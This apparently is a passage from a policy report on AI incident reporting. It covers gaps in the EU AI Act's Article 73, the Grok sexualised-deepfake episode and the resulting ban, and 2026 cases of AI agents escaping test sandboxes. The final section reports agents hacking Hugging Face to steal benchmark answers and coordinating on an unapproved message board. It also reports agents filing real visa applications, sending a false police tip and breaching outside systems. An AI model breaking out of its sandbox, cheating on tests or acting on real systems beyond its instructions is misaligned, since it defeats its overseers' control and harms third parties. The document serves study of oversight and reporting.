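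The supplier of the document-reading system might connect them sooner, because all three firms are its customers. Under the 2026 amendments, if a customer turns a company's general system into a high-risk one, the company must tell that customer about "known limitations and failure modes". After the death, the supplier could warn the bank and the recruitment firm without involving a regulator. The text does not make clear whether the duty covers faults the supplier discovers after the sale. A supplier can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

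### Relief from double reporting

The death is missing from the AI Act's reports because two paragraphs of Article 73 limit what some providers must report under the Act to infringements of fundamental rights. Article 73(10) applies to medical devices and diagnostic tests. Article 73(9) applies to providers of the other listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. For a bank, that law is most likely the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to report major IT incidents.

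There are good reasons for this relief. Without it, the device maker would have to report the same death on two forms within the same ten days, while its engineers were still looking for the cause. The device authority also knows more about hospital software than a general AI authority would.

The relief removes more information in some sectors than in others. In lending, the main harm is an unfair refusal, and the bank still has to report that. If the bank had bought its scoring system from a software firm with no equivalent duty, that firm would be the provider and would have to report everything. For medical devices, the relief removes reports of deaths and injuries, the incidents other sectors would most want to learn from. For an electricity company, it can remove reports of power cuts.

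Article 73(11) could fix much of this. It requires national authorities to notify the Commission of "any serious incident", and the patient's death fits the definition. By default, the medical device authority is also the market surveillance authority for AI in devices. Read literally, Article 73(11) would require that authority to tell the Commission about the death, even though the company reported it under device law. Under a narrower reading, authorities pass on only what companies have sent them under Article 73. The text better supports the literal reading, but the narrower one may prevail in practice, because officials who handle device incidents would have to recognise each one as an AI incident too.

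Even on the literal reading, the notice goes to the Commission but may not reach regulators in another sector. Authorities must use the alert system that EU countries already use for dangerous products. Its notices identify the product, its supply chain, the risk and the measures taken. A notice about the hospital software might therefore name the component, but it need not explain the skipped sentences or how to test for them. Article 73 also doesn't require the Commission to look for common causes or warn other regulators. By contrast, EU law requires the medicines agency to analyse its figures on antibiotics together with other agencies. The Act is more specific about finance, where national supervisors must pass relevant findings about banks to the European Central Bank, but that keeps the information in the same sector.

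The 2026 amendments widened this separation for machinery by removing it from the group of products to which the AI Act applies in full. The Commission must instead write matching requirements, including those on incident reporting, into machinery law by August 2028. If it copies the company's duty to report but not the authority's duty to notify the Commission, reports of incidents with factory robots will stay with machinery regulators. The Commission can now also limit some of the Act's requirements where sector law has equivalent ones, but not those in Article 73.

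Sending one report to several authorities would spare companies duplicate work without losing any information. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU cybersecurity and data protection laws. A similar arrangement for AI would let the device maker file once and the AI authority read the same report, though it would not ensure that anyone there understood the medical details.

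### When the duty begins

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most rules for high-risk systems. According to Recital 40, the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 73, formally, and the AI Office's new supervisory powers |
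| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Published guides give different start dates for the reporting duty in Article 73. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page gives 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Omnibus delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028.

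The central bank is right about the practical effect. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the part of Chapter III that does not apply yet. Article 73 therefore binds no company for now. The device maker in the example has no duty under it until August 2028, and the bank and the recruitment firm have none until December 2027. All three may report voluntarily, and existing duties under medical device and banking law continue.

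Some companies will still have no duty after those dates, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Under Recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit was sold, so a device maker that sells one copy in July 2028 can go on selling the same design without any new obligations. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose this exemption. It is less clear whether a product loses it when a supplier replaces the underlying model with a new version and the device maker itself changes nothing.

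Public bodies must comply by August 2030, but Article 73 would probably not have covered the benefit scandals in Michigan and Australia even if they had happened in the EU. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and those agencies' software mostly followed fixed rules that people had written.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but it appears to have issued only a draft so far. The Commission consulted on the draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, a final version was expected to apply from August 2026. Latvia's central bank still listed the document as a draft after the July amendments. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but it is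 not binding and its dates are outdated.

### When the AI Office is the supervisor

The amendments also changed who supervises some systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the AI Office's exclusive powers from 2 August 2026. The Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, as well as AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise the exceptions, which are regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, police and border systems, and systems that financial institutions provide as part of their services.

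Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision will send it their serious incident reports. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a hiring tool from a company based in Ireland harmed applicants in Portugal, the Office would have to tell the Irish authority, but the rule would not require it to tell the Portuguese one.

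This arrangement helps with some common-mode failures. A company that makes a powerful model and sells products based on it would report to the same office that supervises the model. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed its July 2026 security incident to the AI Office.

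Where a report goes depends on whether the same company made both the model and the tool, but a fault in the model can affect any tool built on it. Suppose the model's maker sells a hiring tool, a rival firm sells another based on the same model, and both tools overlook the same degrees. The maker's report goes to the AI Office in Brussels, while the rival's goes to a national authority, which must then notify the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the shared fault could be noticed there, provided that each report names the model and somebody compares them.

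The amendments also allow the AI Office to use what it collects under its investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to the recitals, if a platform also falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulators may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. These limits protect companies from having a document they hand over for one purpose used against them in another case. As a result, though, a regulator enforcing a different law may learn of a problem and still have to gather its own evidence. Sharing a short description of the fault and how to test for it, separate from the case file, would raise fewer difficulties.

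### Coordination between national authorities

The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps countries apply the Act consistently. It has a standing subgroup for market surveillance authorities, modelled on the groups where national inspectors already discuss products such as toys and machines. This subgroup is the most promising place for a device authority and a financial supervisor to compare incidents, if their countries send representatives from both. Each country must also name a single point of contact, so that foreign authorities and the AI Office know whom to approach.

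When a national authority suspects that a company supervised by the AI Office has broken the rules, it formally sends its reasons to the Office through its contact point. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is reasonable for deciding whether to investigate, but it is a long time for a warning that a model skips sentences in medical letters, so in that case the authority would do better to contact its counterparts directly as well.

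In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that governments were struggling to coordinate regulators across sectors and borders. Countries have organised their authorities differently and some lack capacity, so enforcement may be inconsistent. Officials considered the contact points and stronger EU-level coordination important, but acknowledged there was no quick solution. In a country that divides the work among many sector regulators, a contact point can direct an incoming warning only if its staff know which regulators oversee products with the same component. A register of the Act's high-risk systems will do little to help with that unless it records the model inside each system.

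The AI Office has begun to share some information about incidents. On 16 November, at the second meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, it presented a review of technological developments that covered incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The chairs of the AI Board and the Scientific Panel took part in the meeting. A general review like this is useful background for people outside government, but it cannot replace a warning about a particular fault.

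### Whether outsiders can learn from the reports

The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting* says that the draft reporting template should harmonise the information that providers send to market surveillance authorities. The intended reader is therefore an official who has to decide within a week whether a product is dangerous. Regulators in other sectors need different information. For example, a report might record that software gave 14 patients a low urgency score and that the company has issued an update. The medical device authority can act on that, but a bank supervisor can't. A second report on the same incident might explain that the model skips sentences in translated documents, and that running each letter through the software in both languages exposes the fault. The bank supervisor could ask its banks to run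 that test the next day.

A common format can help with part of this. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The items include the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI model. The Commission says it seeks alignment with this framework and with the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. If many countries used the same items, analysts could count incidents across sectors and find those that involved the same model. Standard items are less good at recording why something failed, which usually takes a few paragraphs from someone who has investigated it. NASA's analysts telephone pilots to get this kind of explanation.

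The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI incidents, was inspired by aviation's safety databases but collects its cases mostly from news coverage. Typical entries range from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 of its incidents and 4,743 related reports. They accept the criticism that a database built on media reports falls short of its original aim of teaching people how to prevent technical failures. They found it more useful for studying what happens after a failure, and concluded that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability.

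After the Tempe crash, a newspaper could report that a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian while its operator watched a television show, but it took federal investigators with access to the car's data to establish that the software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Reports under Article 73 could contain explanations of that kind, because the provider has the data and must investigate. But Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports, and the Act obliges authorities to protect trade secrets. Anonymous summaries, like those NASA publishes, would make the reports useful to regulators, researchers and other companies without naming the product. If a market has few providers, however, readers may still guess whose product it was.

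### Separating reports from liability

Whether companies report the real cause of an incident depends partly on the consequences for them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty several aims, including early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability for providers. These can conflict, because the more candid an explanation is, the more useful it is both as a warning and as evidence against the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that proposals for AI incident reporting in the wider literature also have different and sometimes conflicting goals.

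In aviation, EU law requires staff to report certain safety events and generally bars authorities and employers from using those reports to assign blame or liability. A similar rule for Article 73 would prevent authorities from fining a provider on the basis of its own report, and claimants from using the report in court. The Commission has taken a smaller step for general-purpose models by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Such a report can still be damaging evidence. Providers' liability risk is also rising, because a revised EU law on product liability explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

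The comparison with aviation is limited because NASA's system protects individuals and excludes accidents, whereas Article 73 applies to companies after someone has died or suffered serious harm. The man's family in the example could reasonably object if the device maker could keep the evidence from them by reporting it. A narrower rule could meet most of this objection by protecting only the provider's analysis of the cause and leaving the software, its records and the patient's file available to a court. American law treats the NTSB's reports similarly, and families of crash victims can still sue.

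Stronger protection would make most sense for near misses, which the Act does not oblige anyone to report. If the device maker noticed the skipped sentences before any patient was harmed, it would have no injured person to answer to and little legal reason to tell anyone, but it might tell a body that could not fine it. Since the market surveillance authorities and the AI Office can impose penalties or start the process that leads to them, they would probably need an outside body to receive the reports, as the FAA did.

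## Sexualised AI images: from platform regulators to a change in AI law

In 2026 the EU added two prohibitions to the AI Act in response to sexualised AI images on a social network, which a different EU law regulates. Legislators agreed on the prohibitions just over four months after the images began to spread, without waiting for the regulators who were investigating the network. By comparison, the American road safety regulator took almost four years to require the crash reports that the NTSB had asked for after the Williston crash.

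### The images and the company's response

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs inside his social network X, formerly Twitter. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature in late December 2025. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Within days, users were turning photos of real women and girls into realistic sexualised images without their consent.

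Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced differ widely. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 pictures and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Next Web gives a figure of at least 6,700 sexual images for 5 and 6 January and credits it to AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit. Bloomberg had reported 6,700 as the number per hour, from an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh. The hourly figure is more plausible because it comes to about 1.8 million images over 11 days, fairly close to the campaign group's total, whereas 6,700 in two days would come to only about 37,000.

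People dropped some of the caveats when they repeated these figures. The Record wrote of millions of "nonconsensual intimate images", but the campaign group had counted people in swimwear and had not checked for consent. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) presents the estimate of 23,000 as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January X said that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal. AI Forensics found that users could still get around the restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on the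 service.

### Who investigated

Several authorities opened cases, each under its own law. Malaysia and Indonesia simply blocked Grok.

| Authority | Law | What it can examine | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its service | Opened a formal investigation in late January; still undecided on 3 December |
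| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Whether X protected users from illegal content | Opened on 12 January; narrowed on 14 October; no findings by then |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator | Data protection law | Whether X and xAI used people's photos lawfully | Opened formal investigations on 3 February |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Whether X, whose EU company is in Dublin, did so | Opened an inquiry on 17 February |
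| French prosecutors | Criminal law | Whether anyone committed a crime | Widened an existing inquiry; searched X's Paris office on 3 February |

Ofcom acted first, contacting X on 5 January and giving the company until 9 January to reply, as Mann (2026) reports in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers used their own accounts and devices to audit how X and Grok behaved. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains why it narrowed the investigation in October to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X, but this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to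 £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The lesson had already reached other platforms by then. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission could examine Grok under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the network. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation is not slow by the Commission's standards, since a different case against X took two years and ended in a €120 million fine, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook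 and Chan, 2026). X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government.

### Coordination between British regulators

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is for cases that concern more than one regulator. Ofcom, the ICO and the competition authority set it up in 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined in 2021. Its members agree a yearly plan, study shared subjects such as AI, and have offered companies joint advice on questions that concern several of them. The forum is voluntary and cannot investigate a company or tell a member what to do.

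Ofcom and the ICO also agreed directly with each other, in a joint statement in 2024, to identify companies of interest to both and share information about them. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to consult the Information Commissioner when drafting codes of practice.

Ofcom's and the ICO's powers complemented each other in the Grok case. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, by the law firm Katten, explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on X like any other post but does not cover some chatbots that people use on their own. On 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The ICO opened its investigations the same day and included xAI, because data protection law applies to any organisation that handles personal data.

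The timing suggests that the two regulators had talked. The forum is harder to credit, since they already had a bilateral agreement and Grok had been in the news for a month. A forum like this would be more useful for a fault that only one member knew about. It also could not close the gap in the Online Safety Act, because only Parliament can change the Act.

### When the ban entered the draft

The AI Act's list of prohibited practices, in Article 5, did not originally include sexual deepfakes. The July 2026 amendments, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, added them.

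| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the amendments, without a ban |
| Late December 2025 | xAI releases Grok's editing feature |
| January 2026 | Spain proposes a ban |
| 11 February | A Council working paper contains Spanish and French wording for Article 5 |
| 10 March | The member states' draft includes a ban |
| 11 March | Political groups in the European Parliament agree to include one |
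| 7 May | Parliament and Council reach a deal |
| 27 July | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December | The new prohibitions start to apply |

The evidence strongly suggests that the Grok controversy led to the ban. The Spanish government says it made its proposal after the controversy (La Moncloa, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes*, 2026). The Next Web reports that the ban was never meant to be part of these negotiations. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) credits Parliament with introducing it during the final talks with the Council, but member states were already commenting on Spain's proposal in February. Members of Parliament also pressed for a ban, and 57 of them formed a coalition to support it.

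Concern about sexualised AI images predated the Grok update. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of about twenty girls. A 2024 EU directive required member states to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes of someone without consent. On 18 December 2025, days before the Grok update, the British government announced that it would outlaw "nudification" tools. The Commission had also missed an August 2025 deadline to review the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

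The European Union's recitals, which give reasons for the law, refer to the widespread use of nudification applications and never mention Grok. Legislators were therefore responding to a known problem, but without Grok they would probably have dealt with it later and in another legislative text.

The Commission told a member of Parliament in a letter that existing EU law, including the AI Act, did not ban AI systems that could produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Supporters of the ban therefore no longer had to argue about whether the law had a gap.

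### What the law forbids

The prohibitions cover realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. They also cover child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or launch an AI system in the EU in either of these situations:

- The company intends the system to produce such material, as the makers of nudification apps do.
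- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

Suppose a company sells a general photo editor, and testers find that it undresses the person in a photo whenever they ask for a "medical illustration". The result is foreseeable and reproducible, so the company needs a safeguard such as a filter on finished images. If a user later finds another phrase that defeats the filter, the company has not necessarily broken the law, but it must respond when someone reports the problem. If a user can only get such images by substantially altering the software, the ban does not apply to the company. The ban on use applies to businesses and others who use a system professionally to make such material, but not to private individuals,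 because the AI Act exempts purely personal use. Those individuals may still be committing a crime under national law.

The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so companies will have to do more as the techniques improve. The law also leaves room for authorised testing, because a company can only check whether its system produces child abuse material by trying to make it do so. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

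### Why the lesson moved quickly

Grok posted its sexualised images publicly on X, so anyone with an account could see the harm, and journalists and researchers could count the images without access to the company's records. Robodebt notices, by contrast, went to people in private letters.

There was also little disagreement about the aim. Child abuse images were already illegal everywhere in the EU, and few people defend using AI to undress strangers in photos. The governments that hesitated were mostly worried about the timetable. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Belgium backed the aim but did not want it to delay the bill. Finland opposed new prohibitions because they would push adoption closer to August 2026, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws.

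Much of this was true of nudification apps before Grok, and the EU had not banned them. The Grok affair added scale and a famous company, but the EU probably acted so quickly mainly because a bill was already open. Governments that wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems needed an agreement before 2 August 2026, when those rules would otherwise have started to apply. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill unless it included the ban, according to *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The deadline worked much like the penalty default that Sabel and Zeitlin describe, because failure to agree would have left most governments with rules they did not want.

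The same bill weakened other protections. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies that classify their own systems as not high-risk now have to put less information in the public database.

### Is the rule too narrow?

A rule written quickly after a scandal can respond to the scandal without addressing its cause, and this one does not even cover the whole scandal. The recitals exclude realistic images that leave intimate parts covered and show no explicit activity. A tool that only puts photographed people in bikinis would therefore normally fall outside the ban, although many of the requests to Grok were for such images. The restriction X announced is stricter on this point.

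The cause was also not specific to sexual images. X attached a powerful image editor to a network with millions of users and did not assess in its risk reports how people would misuse it. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She notes that some pictures showed children suffering physical harm. A company could make the same mistake with non-sexual images of violence, or with a voice-cloning tool that people use for fraud, and the new prohibitions would not apply.

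There are good reasons for a narrow ban, though. According to the recitals, it restricts free expression and business, so lawmakers had to tailor it closely. A vague prohibition with fines this large might also stop companies from offering harmless tools. And the safeguards test requires any company that offers an image generator, not just the one behind Grok, to anticipate this misuse, prevent it and respond to reports.

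The DSA already contained a general duty to assess risks, so Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new rule or better enforcement of the old one. Her objection is persuasive for X, because the amendments make a very large platform's own DSA risk assessment the starting point for checking AI within it, and X's assessments left Grok out. The AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act, and the Commission's DSA staff may ask for its opinion on whether a prohibition applies. The two groups of officials therefore have a formal way to compare what they know, but they still need X to describe its service properly or the Commission to make it do so.

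The objection is weaker for small nudification apps, because the DSA's duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The ban lets authorities act directly against these apps, but enforcement will depend on national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports a warning from 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

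## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

Many of the AI agent incidents that came to light in 2026 happened during tests the public could not watch, whereas anyone with an X account could see what Grok was producing. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or filling in forms on websites. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to keep them away from real systems. In several tests in 2026, agents reached real systems belonging to other people.

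### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported a security breach. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models had caused the breach while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The Decoder reports that the models broke in on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of problems for measuring hacking skill.

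The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, working out how to get past the test.

These figures come from three outside investigators whom OpenAI let in, and who describe the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR, a research institute that tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total at OpenAI and looked at events between 26 June and 13 July. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted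 nothing important to their conclusions. They relied on OpenAI's cooperation to get evidence that a transport accident investigator could have demanded.

OpenAI was under pressure to cooperate. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. Five days later, a second Fortune article (2026) described a 23-page report by Hugging Face, to which OpenAI had contributed. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators.

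### Other companies' incidents

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, AI developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. METR had already documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions, and OpenAI had disclosed a separate sandbox escape the day before it admitted to the breach.

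In October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the one that attracted the most attention. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

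*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) also reports incidents at OpenAI and Google. The table shows how each one became public.

| Developer and incident | Who was affected | How the news got out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents broke in to steal test answers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported a breach, and OpenAI admitted its part the following week |
| OpenAI: an agent breached a statistics portal | Australia's Medicare, the public health insurer | OpenAI emailed a general public inbox a month after discovering the breach |
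| Google: its Gemini model hacked companies during an outside laboratory's test | Three companies | Google told the public after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it |
| Anthropic: a model filed visa applications | US State Department | Anthropic told the government, and the public in October |
| Anthropic: a model sent a false tip in July | Philadelphia police | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

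No mandatory report brought any of these cases to public attention. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from an AI governance think tank, makes the same point about the earlier ones. The public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached.

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had an agreement to privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies used it. If the agreement had worked well in July, OpenAI's competitors would have had less reason to ask for details through the press.

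The visa case is the easiest to turn into a lesson. Suppose a bank tests an agent on a practice copy of its payments system and the copy crashes. If the test computer can also reach the real payments system, the agent may complete the task there and move customers' money. Telling the agent to use the practice copy is weak protection, because Anthropic's model had been given such a task and went elsewhere when it could not finish. Cutting the connection to the real system removes the opportunity. A hospital testing an agent on invented patients and an electricity company testing one on a simulated grid need the same precaution. This is a common-mode lesson in Toft and Reynolds's sense, because it applies to regulators whose sectors otherwise have little in common.

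### Why reporting duties mostly did not apply

The EU's rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply, so the relevant duty was the one on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach.

Lawyers disagree about whether the breach had to be reported. Fischer and Presta point out that it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The visa applications show how an incident could fall outside the definition, since they involved no security breach and did no obvious damage.

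Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and then opened an investigation. It seems to have been preliminary. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. An investigation could settle that question, which affects every developer.

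A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. The law defines these incidents narrowly, counting the loss of control over a model, for example, only when someone dies or is injured.

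Laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it, and that no federal law clearly requires companies to report one. Federal hacking law also helps little, because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and no person intended to in these cases.

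These laws therefore measure an incident by the harm it did. That is a sensible way to decide which accidents need officials' immediate attention, but a poor way to find out that a safeguard has failed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got past OpenAI's controls, and the damage they then did depended largely on what they were looking for.

### What the White House asked for

On 29 September 2026 the main American AI companies signed an accord with the White House, promising four layers of controls and audits. Days later President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force; "super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary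 in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and other incidents to federal officials.

The next day three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI agent training and testing. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices define two kinds of event.

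- In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator had set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- A control near miss did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The practices treat it as a different problem when a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving. Hoefer explains that this is because the computer system is the target in an ordinary cyberattack, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. By this definition the visa applications look like a control incident, although they would not count under California's law.

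The practices also state that companies should afterwards preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart the system. This is much closer to an accident investigation than filling in a form is. But companies may ignore the practices, and it is unclear what law backs the task force's use of "must". The reports go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, none of which supervises hospitals or banks.

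### Whether bank regulators acted

The news reached the financial industry almost at once. On 23 July, Crosman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* that the intrusion had not affected finance directly but was a warning to banks starting to use agents.

Earlier in the year, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had replaced its guidance on the risks of banks' models. The new guidance excluded generative and agentic AI because they were new and changing quickly. In September, a group of state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

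Financial regulators in several countries then took up the subject within a few weeks of each other.

| Date in 2026 | Regulator | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October (reported) | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Guidelines that make financial firms accountable for AI supplied by other companies |
| 13 October (reported) | The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators | Asked banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems |
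| 13 October (reported) | Bank of England and European Central Bank | Pressed banks to improve their recovery plans |
| 15 October | New Zealand's central bank and financial markets regulator | Set out what they expect firms to do about cyber risk from advanced AI |
| 4 November | OCC | A framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI |
| November | APRA, the Australian regulator of banks and insurers | Announced that its 2027 stress test would model disruption caused by AI for the first time |
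| 19 November | The head of MAS | Warned consumers not to give AI agents their bank login details |

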